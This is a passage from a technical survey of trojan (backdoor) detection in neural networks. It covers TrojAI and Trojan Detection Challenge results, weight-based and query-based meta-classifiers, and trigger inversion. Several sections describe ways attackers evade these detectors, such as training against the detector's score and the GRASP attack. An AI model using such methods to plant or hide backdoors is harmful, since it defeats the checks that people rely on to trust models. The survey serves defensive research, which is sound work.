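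Huster and colleagues' results for the September 2022 round are inconsistent. With sorting, the detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the leaderboard, but they also report AUCs of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81 for the round's three architectures. If each architecture accounts for a third of the models, about a third of all clean–trojaned pairs have the same architecture, and the average AUC for those pairs is 0.85. Even if the detector ranked every other pair correctly, the overall AUC would be only 0.95. The two results must therefore come from different test models or settings, so it is unclear how much sorting lowers the AUC in this round.

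### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Most of these rounds used fine-tuned models, which suit the method. Networks that started from different random weights are harder for a linear classifier to separate. Huster and colleagues took a set of such networks from a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition, which tested whether detectors could find trojans designed to be hard to detect.

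For the detection track, the organisers built 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned. They trained equal numbers on each of four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (objects in 10 and 100 classes), and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each dataset, entrants received 250 networks labelled clean or trojaned and had to classify others whose labels were withheld. Entrants could use the original images but were not allowed to train more trojaned networks, which would have favoured teams with more computing power.

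Half of the trojans used a small patch of random black and white pixels, and the other half blended a random pattern into the entire picture. Either way, the trigger made the network assign pictures of every class to one target class. To make detection harder, the organisers started each trojaned network from the parameters of a clean one and penalised it for differing from clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally on pictures with the wrong trigger.

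Because of this, existing detectors performed poorly. Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, had an AUC of 0.74, and the query-based meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues had 0.63. But the top three entries had AUCs between 0.995 and 0.9998. The winning team, Exness, computed simple statistics for each layer and fitted simple regression models to them.

Huster and colleagues tested their linear detector on the 1,000 networks with public labels, repeatedly holding out 10% of the networks and averaging the results.

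| Pictures | Network | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Five-layer convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting made a large difference on three of the four collections. The scores of 0.87 and 0.90 are some way below the competition winners' overall scores, though the competition used different test networks.

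Networks that start from random weights don't always need sorting. Without it, the detector reached 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and on the LavaWorld agents, which Huster and colleagues describe as starting from random weights. The trojan may have shifted the weights throughout a tensor, as with the networks that Clemens classified from unsorted weights.

Huster and colleagues then trained 400 networks of their own on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some were clean and others had either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger. Every trojan worked 100% of the time. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for the detector to reach an AUC above 0.95, but it did poorly without sorting, especially on the convolutional networks.

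These networks also allowed a test on an unfamiliar trigger. With sorting, a detector trained on watermark trojans recognised checkerboard trojans with an AUC of 0.83 in fully connected networks and 0.97 in convolutional ones. Training on checkerboard trojans and testing on watermark trojans gave AUCs of 1.00 and 0.99. The detector can't have been relying on traces of one particular pattern. But only the trigger was unfamiliar, because both groups of networks had the same builders, training data and architectures.

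### Where the method fails

The clearest failure is the second object detection round, with an AUC of 0.52. Huster and colleagues attribute it to differences in distribution and triggers between the training and test models. Too few training models can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored 0.97 in the question answering round, which also had 40 training models per architecture. The best entry in the object detection round, from Purdue, used trigger inversion, which depends less on what earlier trojaned models looked like.

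The method can still do poorly with too few training models, and it generally needs about 50 per architecture. TrojAI's ninth round, a mixture of text tasks from January 2022, had 210 training models, but they covered three tasks and three architectures, which left about 23 for each classifier. Many of the classifiers did poorly. After NIST released the test models, Huster and colleagues added some of them to the training data and evaluated the detector on the holdout set. Every classifier then had an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was 0.77, still well below the 0.97 of the later question answering round.

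In that ninth round, question answering was the hardest task, and the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two simpler language models. Huster and colleagues say this supports the idea that a trojan is easier to hide in a network with spare capacity, and they suggest using models no larger than the task requires. Reese and colleagues also show that ICSI's accuracy falls as models grow, but they warn that larger models produce more features, which makes overfitting more likely with the same number of training examples. The September 2022 round doesn't fit the pattern very well. The unsorted detector scored 0.96 on MobileNet, which is designed to be small, and 0.98 to 1.00 on ResNets and vision transformers.

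A buyer who wants to check a fine-tuned copy of a popular public model would need labelled models to train a detector. The buyer could make them by fine-tuning 50 more copies and planting trojans in half of them. That is affordable for a small image classifier but not for a very large language model. The buyer would also have to guess how the attacker trained the trojan.

### Is the detector finding trojans or training differences?

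A linear detector can work only if trojaned models tend to differ from clean ones in the same weights and in the same direction. This is surprising because the trojans within a round can have different triggers and target classes. One explanation is that many trojans need some of the same internal features. For example, a model that reacts to coloured polygons needs early layers that respond to sharp-edged patches of a single colour, regardless of the target class.

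Another explanation is that the detector recognises how the test team trained the model. In the 2022 competition, each trojaned network started as a clean one and was then trained further with extra penalties. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the winning entries that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they call good news for defenders. But the extra training could have left the mark, and a clean network given the same training might have it too. In LavaWorld, training for a trojaned agent continued until it passed a test on triggered games as well as ordinary ones. If this usually took longer than training a clean agent, a classifier could identify many trojaned agents from the effects of longer training.

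A detector that relies on such differences could still catch an attacker who uses the same training recipe. But it would be easier to evade, because the attacker could keep the trojan and change the recipe. It might also flag an honest developer's model if its training resembled the attacker's.

The linear detector failed in the second object detection round, in which NIST trained some clean models on decoy triggers to rule out such a shortcut. The decoys may explain the failure, but the round also differed in its test distribution, its kinds of trigger and its models' spare capacity.

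A better-controlled experiment would train pairs of models from the same starting weights, for the same number of steps, on the same pictures with the same polygons. The only difference would be the labels on the triggered pictures, which would be correct for the clean model and wrong for the trojaned one. If the detector still separated the two groups, it would be responding to the trojan. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that its earlier success came from the other differences in training.

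## How do classifiers that query the model work?

A query-based meta-classifier classifies a model by its outputs, so reordering the model's hidden units doesn't change the result. The best-known example is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues designed for a defender with only black-box access. The defender also needs a small set of clean examples for the same task to train shadow models.

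### Shadow models with random trojans

The defender doesn't know what trojan the attacker used, so MNTD trains its shadow models on many different ones. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. Every trojan follows the same formula, which turns an ordinary input $x$ into a triggered input $x'$:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. For each shadow model, the defender draws all three at random, along with the target class and the share of poisoned examples (5% to 50%).

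For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.2 where the trigger has a value of 1.0. If the pixel is outside the mask, it stays at 0.2. Inside the mask, an opaque trigger ($\alpha = 0$) changes it to 1.0, while a faint one with $\alpha = 0.9$ changes it only to 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The formula therefore covers both a small solid patch and a faint pattern blended into the whole picture. In a sound recording, the mask selects a stretch of time instead of an area.

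In the main experiments, the defender trained 2,048 trojaned shadow models this way, and 2,048 clean ones that started from different random weights.

### Training the queries and the classifier together

MNTD uses ten queries. A model with ten classes gives ten scores for each query, so joining the outputs produces a list of 100 numbers. For shadow model $f_i$ and queries $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$, this list is

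$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,f_i(x_k)\,\big],$$

where $\|$ means placing the outputs end to end. The meta-classifier is a small two-layer neural network, $META$, with weights $\theta$. It turns the list into a single score, which is higher for models that are more likely to contain a trojan.

The defender could choose the queries at random and train only the meta-classifier. But a trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so random queries may reveal little. MNTD starts with random queries and then improves them and the meta-classifier together:

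$$\min_{\theta,\,X}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(META(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\, b_i\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 for a trojaned shadow model and 0 for a clean one, and $L$ is the cross-entropy. Each training step computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the meta-classifier's weights and the queries' pixels, then adjusts both. The shadow models stay fixed. Computing these gradients requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. The model under test only has to process the finished queries.

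A toy example shows how gradient descent improves a query. Suppose pictures have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and clean models give some class a score of $0.2x_1$, while trojaned models give it $0.2x_1 + 0.5x_2$. For the query (1, 0), both scores are 0.2. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the trojaned models' score and nothing to the clean models' score. If the meta-classifier treats a high score as a sign of a trojan, gradient descent will keep raising that pixel. At (1, 1), the score is 0.2 for clean models and 0.7 for trojaned ones.

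Real trojaned models respond to many different patterns, so ten queries have to be a compromise among them. Xu and colleagues found that their tuned queries for handwritten digits emphasised small local patterns, similar to most triggers in the training set. Using untuned queries lowered the AUC by up to 30%.

Gradient descent can't make a small change to a word, so for text, MNTD tunes the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The defender then needs access to the layer that holds these numbers, not just to the model's inputs and outputs.

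### The original results

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker half of each task's training data and the defender a separate 2%. The defender's shadow models were therefore much worse at their ordinary task than the models under test. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models had an accuracy of 39%, compared with 61% for clean models under test. For each kind of trojan, the test used 256 clean and 256 trojaned models, and none of the test trojans had appeared in the training set.

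The table gives the AUCs of MNTD, a variant that learns from clean models alone, and Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion method.

| Task | Trigger | MNTD | Clean models only | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
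| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use | Patch | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
| Electricity use | Blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Film reviews | Added words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | – |

Neural Cleanse has no results for the last two tasks because it looks for one class that stands out from the rest, which requires at least three classes. It also did no better than chance when the trigger shifted every class by one. MNTD had an AUC of at least 0.98 on these trojans, although its shadow models contained only trojans with a single target class.

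A buyer also needs a threshold score above which to flag a model as trojaned. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), MNTD uses the median score of the training shadow models. This makes sense for the shadow models, because half of them are trojaned. It may work less well if better-trained models generally score higher or lower, and a high AUC would not reveal the problem, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

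### Learning from clean models alone

The variant without trojaned shadow models learns what clean models have in common and flags any model that looks different. It minimises

$$\min_{\theta,\,\rho,\,X}\; \frac{1}{2}\,\ell_2(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; \rho - META(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta)\big) - \rho,$$

where $\ell_2(\theta)$ measures the size of the meta-classifier's weights and $\rho$ is the threshold. In this variant, a low score is suspicious. The last term rewards a high threshold, while the sum adds a penalty for each clean model that scores below it.

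The constant $\nu$ sets the balance between them. Raising the threshold $\rho$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the last term by $\varepsilon$ and increases the penalty by $\varepsilon/\nu$ times the share of clean models below the threshold. These effects cancel when that share equals $\nu$, so with $\nu = 0.1$, about 10% of the clean shadow models end up below the threshold.

This variant would suit a defender who does not know how to build realistic trojans, but its results were erratic. Xu and colleagues do not establish why. One likely cause is that the variant's objective does not reward queries for separating clean models from trojaned ones. The tuned queries for MNIST looked like ordinary digits, and trojaned models are trained to behave normally on those.

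### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) also trained queries and a classifier together in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. Their classifier has a single layer, and their objective adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns over ones that look like static. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has a penalty of 0.6, while 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a penalty of 1.8. During training, they also switched off random units in the networks so that the patterns would depend less on the details of any one network.

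The trojans were narrower than those in MNTD. Each one used a small patch from a set of 20 to make the network misclassify pictures of one source class as one target class. Ten patches appeared only in the training models and the other ten only in the test models. Each experiment used 800 to 1,000 networks for training.

To find out how much the tuning contributed, Kolouri and colleagues trained the same classifier on the networks' outputs for random patterns. These are the AUCs:

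| Pictures | Type of network | 10 random patterns | 1 tuned pattern | 5 tuned patterns | 10 tuned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | VGG | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

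Random patterns worked fairly well only on MNIST, and only when the networks were heavily poisoned. Those networks were trained on at least half as many poisoned pictures as clean ones, which probably left side effects throughout each network. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio of poisoned to clean pictures to 1%, detection with random patterns fell to almost 60%, while detection with five tuned patterns stayed above 95%.

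They suggest that each tuned pattern becomes a collection of many trigger-like shapes, so a network that has learned to react to one small patch will probably react to something in the pattern. This would also explain why the patterns worked less well on triggers of a different size. On traffic signs, patterns trained on 7 × 7 pixel patches had an AUC of 0.83 on 5 × 5 patches, and the reverse test gave 0.80.

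### One-pixel signatures

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, used fixed queries instead of training them. The method starts with a black picture, changes one pixel, and tries every brightness for it. For each class $k$, it records the highest probability that the network $f$ gives:

$$S_k(i,j) = \max_{v}\; p_f\big(y = k \mid I_{i,j,v}\big).$$

Here $I_{i,j,v}$ is the black picture with the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ set to brightness $v$. If the network's probability for "8" is 0.10, 0.14 and 0.31 at three brightness levels, the signature at that pixel is 0.31. Repeating this for every pixel produces one image per class. An ordinary image classifier then learns to tell the signatures of clean networks from those of trojaned ones.

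The signatures of trojaned networks had higher peaks on average. The difference was small on MNIST, where the average signatures peaked at 0.33 for trojaned networks and 0.27 for clean ones. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the peaks were 0.90 for trojaned networks and 0.07 for clean ones.

Huang and colleagues trained the detector on networks with random patches as triggers and tested it on networks whose triggers were small pictures of clothing. It correctly classified 96% of the MNIST networks, 88% of the traffic sign networks and 89% of the ImageNet networks. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 54% to 61% of the same networks. For MNIST, training on 25 clean and 25 trojaned networks was enough to reach about 95% accuracy.

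The signature needs far more queries than the other two methods. An MNIST picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so trying 256 brightness levels for each pixel takes 200,704 queries per network. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels would take 12.8 million, even if the method changes all three colour channels together. This would be impractical with an online service that charges for each query or limits the number of queries.

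A single pixel also can't reproduce a patch or a colour filter, so the method relies on trojaned networks being unusually sensitive to isolated bright spots. That seems plausible for small patches but much less so for a trigger that recolours the whole picture.

### What later tests found

All three methods had high accuracy on trojans that weren't designed to evade them. MNTD did much worse on the harder-to-detect trojans in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that MNTD detected ordinary trojans in malware classifiers with an AUC of 0.96 but missed a more selective trojan.

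Xu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can evade MNTD every time. The attacker adds the detector's score to the loss when training the trojaned model:

$$\min_f\; L_{train}(f) + \lambda\, META(\mathcal{R}_f(X);\theta).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of evasion relative to ordinary accuracy and the trojan's success. The model then learns to produce harmless-looking outputs for those ten queries without reducing accuracy or the trojan's success much. A model can be trained to evade litmus patterns in the same way.

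As a defence, Xu and colleagues gave the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuned only the queries to fit them. An attacker can then practise against a similar detector but not the actual one. Against attackers who did this, the detector's average AUC across the nine tests was 0.89, and the lowest was 0.76.

Later attacks were more effective against the standard version of MNTD. *Game of Trojans* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks can reduce its AUC to zero or nearly zero. An AUC of zero means that the detector gives every clean model a higher trojan score than every trojaned one. A defender who knew about the attack could reverse the ranking, but would then miss ordinary trojans.

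### Queries compared with weights

A buyer with black-box access can only query the model. But unlike weight analysis, MNTD needs clean data to train its shadow models. That data doesn't have to match the original training data exactly. When Xu and colleagues trained MNIST shadow models on digits from a different collection, the AUCs were still 0.99 and 1.00.

Query-based detectors are fast once trained. On MNIST, MNTD took 2.6 milliseconds per model, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Preparing MNTD took about 14 hours, mostly to train 4,096 shadow models at 12 seconds each, so it saves time overall only after scanning about 860 models. With 256 shadow models, which still gave good results, it saves time after fewer than 60.

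The preparation takes much more computation for larger networks. If each shadow model took an hour to train, training 4,096 of them would take 171 days on one machine. Weight analysis requires a similar amount of computation, though the linear detector of Huster and colleagues needed far fewer labelled models. The later TrojAI rounds supplied too few labelled models for MNTD's original design.

Querying has a clearer advantage when the architecture is unfamiliar. The linear detector needs a separate classifier for each architecture, but a query-based detector can test any network that accepts the same inputs and has the same classes.

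Xu and colleagues tested whether MNTD works on unfamiliar architectures, using networks of six architectures that tell dogs from cats. They trained MNTD on five architectures and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each architecture in turn. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each test used only 16 clean and 16 trojaned models, which gives a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between architectures may be due to chance. In a similar test on MNIST, a classifier using one-pixel signatures was correct for 77% to 85% of networks with an unfamiliar architecture. Kolouri and colleagues found that their patterns also worked on new types of network, with some loss of accuracy.

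MNTD's requirement that all models have the same classes is a serious limitation. Its classifier takes a fixed-length list in which each position always refers to the same class. In TrojAI's first round, class 3 could be a different traffic sign in every model, and in the image classification round of September 2022 even the number of classes varied. A detector for such a round has to ignore the order of the classes or convert the outputs into statistics that mean the same thing for every model.

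### Why a query has to set off the trojan

If a trojaned model and a clean model give identical answers to every query, their rows in the meta-classifier's table are identical, and no classifier can tell them apart. In practice, their answers usually differ a little, but so do the answers of any two clean models. The classifier can detect the trojan only if its effect on the answers is large compared with this ordinary variation.

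Suppose clean models' scores on a query have a standard deviation $s$, and a trojan raises the average by $\delta$ without changing the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC from that query alone is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.1$, a side effect of $\delta = 0.02$ gives an AUC of 0.56. A query that sets off the trojan might change the score by 0.5, which gives an AUC above 0.999.

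Adding queries improves detection slowly. Ten independent queries with the weak side effect would give a combined AUC of 0.67, and reaching 0.95 would take about 135. The actual number would be higher because real queries aren't independent: a model that gives an unusual answer to one will often do so on similar ones.

Conditional triggers make this worse, because a query has to imitate both the right sign and a correctly placed trigger. A black picture with one bright pixel imitates neither. The decoys that the test teams used in training also make a rough imitation less likely to have any effect.

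### Candidate triggers as queries in TrojAI

SRI's detectors in TrojAI dealt with this by using inputs that already contained possible triggers. One of these detectors, the gradient detector described earlier, combines queries with access to the weights.

In the last layer, the size of the gradient depends on whether the trigger sets off the trojan. For an input with features $z$, the gradient for the correct class's row of weights is $(1 - \hat{y})z$, up to sign, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's probability for that class. Suppose the input is a stop sign with a candidate trigger. A clean model might still give "stop" a probability of 0.98, so the factor $(1 - \hat{y})$ is 0.02. If the trigger sets off a trojan and the probability falls to 0.02, the factor is 0.98, which is 49 times as large. With the wrong trigger, the trojaned model also gives "stop" a probability of 0.98, so its gradient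 looks normal.

SRI summarised the gradients of each layer in histograms and fed the histograms to a network whose output does not depend on the order of the layers or the triggered inputs. The detector worked well on image classifiers and PDF malware models, with cross-entropies of 0.41 and 0.39. It failed in the second object detection round, where its cross-entropy was 0.76, slightly worse than giving every model a 0.5 probability of being trojaned.

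For that round, SRI also tried confusion matrices, which count how often a model mistakes one class for another. Here is an invented example for one candidate trigger, placed on ten signs of each class:

| True class | Model says "stop" | Model says "speed limit" | Model says "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Yield | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The nine stop signs that the model classifies as speed limit signs suggest a trojan. The attacker could have chosen any pair of classes, so the suspicious number could be anywhere off the table's diagonal. SRI's network therefore gives the same output however the classes are numbered. Renumbering them moves the rows and columns together, so correct answers stay on the diagonal. This design solves the problem MNTD would have with models whose classes differ.

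With confusion matrices, the AUC in the second object detection round rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the cross-entropy fell to 0.59. If both detectors used the same inputs, some of those inputs must have changed the models' answers. That would suggest gradients failed because the triggers left inconsistent traces in the weights, rather than because no input set off a trojan. If the inputs were different, better candidate triggers could explain the improvement.

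The standard error of the 0.76 is about 0.035, so the result is clearly better than chance. It is not measurably different from the 0.75 that ICSI achieved using weight statistics, and it is well below the 0.93 of Purdue's trigger inversion detector.

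## How did detection accuracy change across the rounds?

Detection accuracy rose and fell over the program. In image classification, the best AUC fell from 0.97 in the first round to between 0.91 and 0.93 in the next three, then reached 0.99 in 2022. Detectors scored almost perfectly on two sets of malware classifiers, then only about 0.7 on models that classify network traffic.

The table gives the highest AUC for each round, excluding text tasks. Where detectors tied, it gives the result with the lower cross-entropy. The scores come from results tables by Reese and colleagues, NIST's announcement of the Round 1 holdout results, and Huster and colleagues' paper on the linear detector. A dash means none of these sources lists a score for that round.

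| Round | Test models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Team | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, Jun 2020 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.22 | IceTorch | not stated |
| Image classification, Aug 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.34 | Purdue | trigger inversion |
| Image classification, Dec 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.32 | Purdue | trigger inversion |
| Image classification, Feb 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 | SRI | trigger inversion |
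| Image classification, Sep 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Peraton | linear weight classifier |
| Object detection, Aug 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 | Purdue | trigger inversion |
| Object detection, Feb 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 | Purdue | trigger inversion |
| LavaWorld, Jul 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Peraton | linear weight classifier |
| Randomized LavaWorld, Aug 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.06 | SRI | probably input sensitivity |
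| Colorful Memory, Sep 2024 | 48 | – | – | – | – |
| Simulated driving, Oct 2024 | 80 | – | – | – | – |
| PDF malware, Dec 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 | ICSI | weight statistics |
| Android malware, Nov 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 | ICSI | weight statistics |
| Network traffic, Feb 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 | SRI | trigger inversion |
| Network traffic, Mar 2024 | 48 | – | – | – | – |
| Windows programs, Aug 2024 | 462 | – | – | – | – |
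| Cyber-git, Dec 2024 | 60 | – | – | – | – |

The leaderboards may contain better entries. Reese and colleagues mention that a team from the University of California San Diego did well in December 2020, but they give no number. For the early rounds, NIST's main results table showed only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, so it could omit one with a higher AUC. ICSI's scores may also come from a different set of models, as explained below.

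### A pass mark in the early image rounds

Purdue's AUC barely changed over the first four image rounds, at 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90. The test teams were making the trojans more varied, so a flat score could mean that the detectors were improving just fast enough to keep up.

The pass mark may also have kept the scores flat. Purdue's cross-entropies in those rounds were 0.30, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.32, all slightly better than the 0.3465 needed to pass. Reese and colleagues found that teams tended to try more experimental methods once they had passed a round, and that these methods often did worse. In February 2021, the team that included Purdue began with a poor submission, then made three that did very well on the training models but poorly on the withheld ones. The next submission passed. Later submissions brought some small gains, but the last three were much worse. A team whose scores follow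 this pattern may not have reached the limit of its method.

The scores do seem to be from the test sets. The final report lists an AUC of 0.91 for Purdue, which worked with Perspecta, and the notes with Perspecta's submission code list 0.91 on the test set and 0.92 on the holdout set for its Round 1 entry. In Round 2, one of the joint team's submissions had an AUC of 0.89 on the test set and 0.87 on the holdout set. Its cross-entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.38, so it would have failed on the holdout models, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

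The September 2022 round used fine-tuned models, which made weight analysis easier, so the best weight-based detector's score of 0.99 doesn't show that detectors had become better at the earlier task. SRI's trigger inversion detector did worse on image classifiers in that round than in February 2021, with its AUC falling from 0.93 to 0.86.

### How trigger inversion works

Neural Cleanse, one of the earliest trigger inversion methods, looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that turn clean pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a chosen class $k$:

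$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,t),\, k\big) + \lambda \sum_j |m_j|.$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered picture to class $k$. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the loss and this penalty. The detector adjusts the mask and the pattern in small steps to lower the total.

A large enough mask can turn pictures into almost any class, since it could cover the whole picture with an example of that class. An unusually small mask is therefore evidence of a trojan. Suppose a model has five classes and the smallest masks that work cover 62, 58, 65, 9 and 60 pixels. The model probably has a trojan that targets the fourth class, because training has given it a shortcut to that class.

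Purdue's K-Arm avoids running a full search for every class by dividing the work into short rounds. In each round, it picks one class, favouring those whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a class whose trigger shrinks slowly at first can still be picked later. In one TrojAI model, the true target's trigger was still larger than many others in the fifth round before it stood out. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, another established method.

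A search for a trigger can also produce hundreds of scattered pixels that fool the model but look nothing like a real patch. SRI's TopoTrigger adds a penalty for each disconnected piece to push the search towards one compact shape. Another penalty makes repeated searches find different candidates, in case the first is not the attacker's trigger. SRI found that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models used to train the detector's final classifier.

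To find triggers that are filters, such as a sepia tone, Purdue's FeatureRE looks for a pattern in the network's internal features as well as in the picture. The team's UNICORN learns a transformation of the picture and looks for the trigger in the result, so it can find changes that would look spread out or complicated as pixels.

Object detection makes the search much longer because one picture contains many boxes. Existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model in the first object detection round, where the limit was 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN brings this down to a few minutes:

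1. Use a few clean pictures to pick the pairs of source and target class that are most likely to be involved.
2. Place a trial trigger near an object and adjust it for a few steps to push all the boxes towards the target class.
3. Keep only the boxes that respond strongly, and continue adjusting the trigger for those.
4. Flag the model if the finished trigger changes enough boxes with enough confidence.

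ODSCAN also restricts the trigger to polygons, which rules out faint changes spread across the picture. This is sensible for a physical object such as a sticker, but it uses knowledge of TrojAI's triggers that a buyer might not have. Deciding whether a model is trojaned is still difficult, because ordinary adversarial patches can have an attack success rate above 50% on clean models, and the triggers that ODSCAN recovers from trojaned models often reach only 50–70%. ODSCAN therefore also considers the model's confidence in each box. On 594 models from the two object detection rounds, it classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

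All these searches depend on following a gradient towards the trigger. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington found that a trojaned model's output often changes slowly around inputs with the trigger, so an approximate trigger also works and the search can use it to find the right direction. They then built an attack, GRASP, that makes the model respond only to a more exact trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based trigger inversion without making the trojan less effective.

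### ICSI's weight statistics in seven rounds

ICSI has the longest series of results for a single weight-based approach. Reese and colleagues identify the rounds only by number and general task, but NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds in order, so most numbers can be matched to a name. The average model size in this table is the total storage for each round's models divided by the number of models.

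| Number | Round | Average model size | Training models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware, Dec 2022 | 0.2 MB | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection, Feb 2023 | 295 MB | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | LavaWorld, Jul 2023 | 0.3 MB | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Question answering, Aug 2023 | 572 MB | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Randomized LavaWorld, Aug 2023 | 69 MB | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
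| 17 | Android malware, Nov 2023 | 8 MB | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Network traffic, Feb or Mar 2024 | 61 MB | 48 or 384 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Round 18 could be either of the two network traffic rounds, which came between the Android round and the language-model round that Reese and colleagues call Round 19. The Round 18 AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, because each network traffic round had only 48 test models. The cross-entropy is worse than a detector would get by always giving a probability of 0.5.

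Reese and colleagues don't state whether ICSI measured these scores on test, holdout or training models. The question answering result is also suspicious. If half the models are trojaned, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can't have a cross-entropy much below 0.10, even with ideal probabilities and the most favourable pattern of mistakes. A leaderboard score of 0.09 would have been far better than the 0.34 that Huster and colleagues list for the best competing entry. The number may be a misprint or come from a different set of models.

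Detection AUC was nearly perfect in the three rounds with the smallest models and ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 in the other four. AUC did not always fall as models got larger, although the overall pattern fits ICSI's view that trojans are harder to find in large models. AUC was 0.95 for the largest models, which did question answering, and 0.72 for network traffic models about a tenth of their size. Android malware models were about 50 times as large as PDF malware models, but AUC was no lower for them.

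### Comparing similar rounds

The task, architectures, triggers, training sets and starting weights often changed together, so most changes in accuracy have no single clear cause. A few pairs of rounds are similar enough to compare.

The August and December 2020 rounds are the most similar pair, differing mainly in the adversarial training that Kulp-McDowall announced for December. Purdue's AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.92 and SRI's from 0.88 to 0.91, while Indiana University Bloomington's fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Purdue's change is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03, so there is no clear sign that adversarial training helped or hurt detection. The teams could also change their detectors between the rounds.

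Indiana's cross-entropy fell from 6.19 to 1.54, probably because its detector made fewer very confident mistakes. The detector's ranking of the models did not improve and may have worsened.

LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld can also be compared because both rounds trained agents from random weights, used two architectures and supplied more than 200 training models. But the randomized round had a different trigger, and its models were about 200 times as large. The linear detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.89 and ICSI's from 0.99 to 0.95, while SRI's best score stayed at 1.00. The linear detector's drop is too large to be chance, but it could be due to either the trigger or the size of the models.

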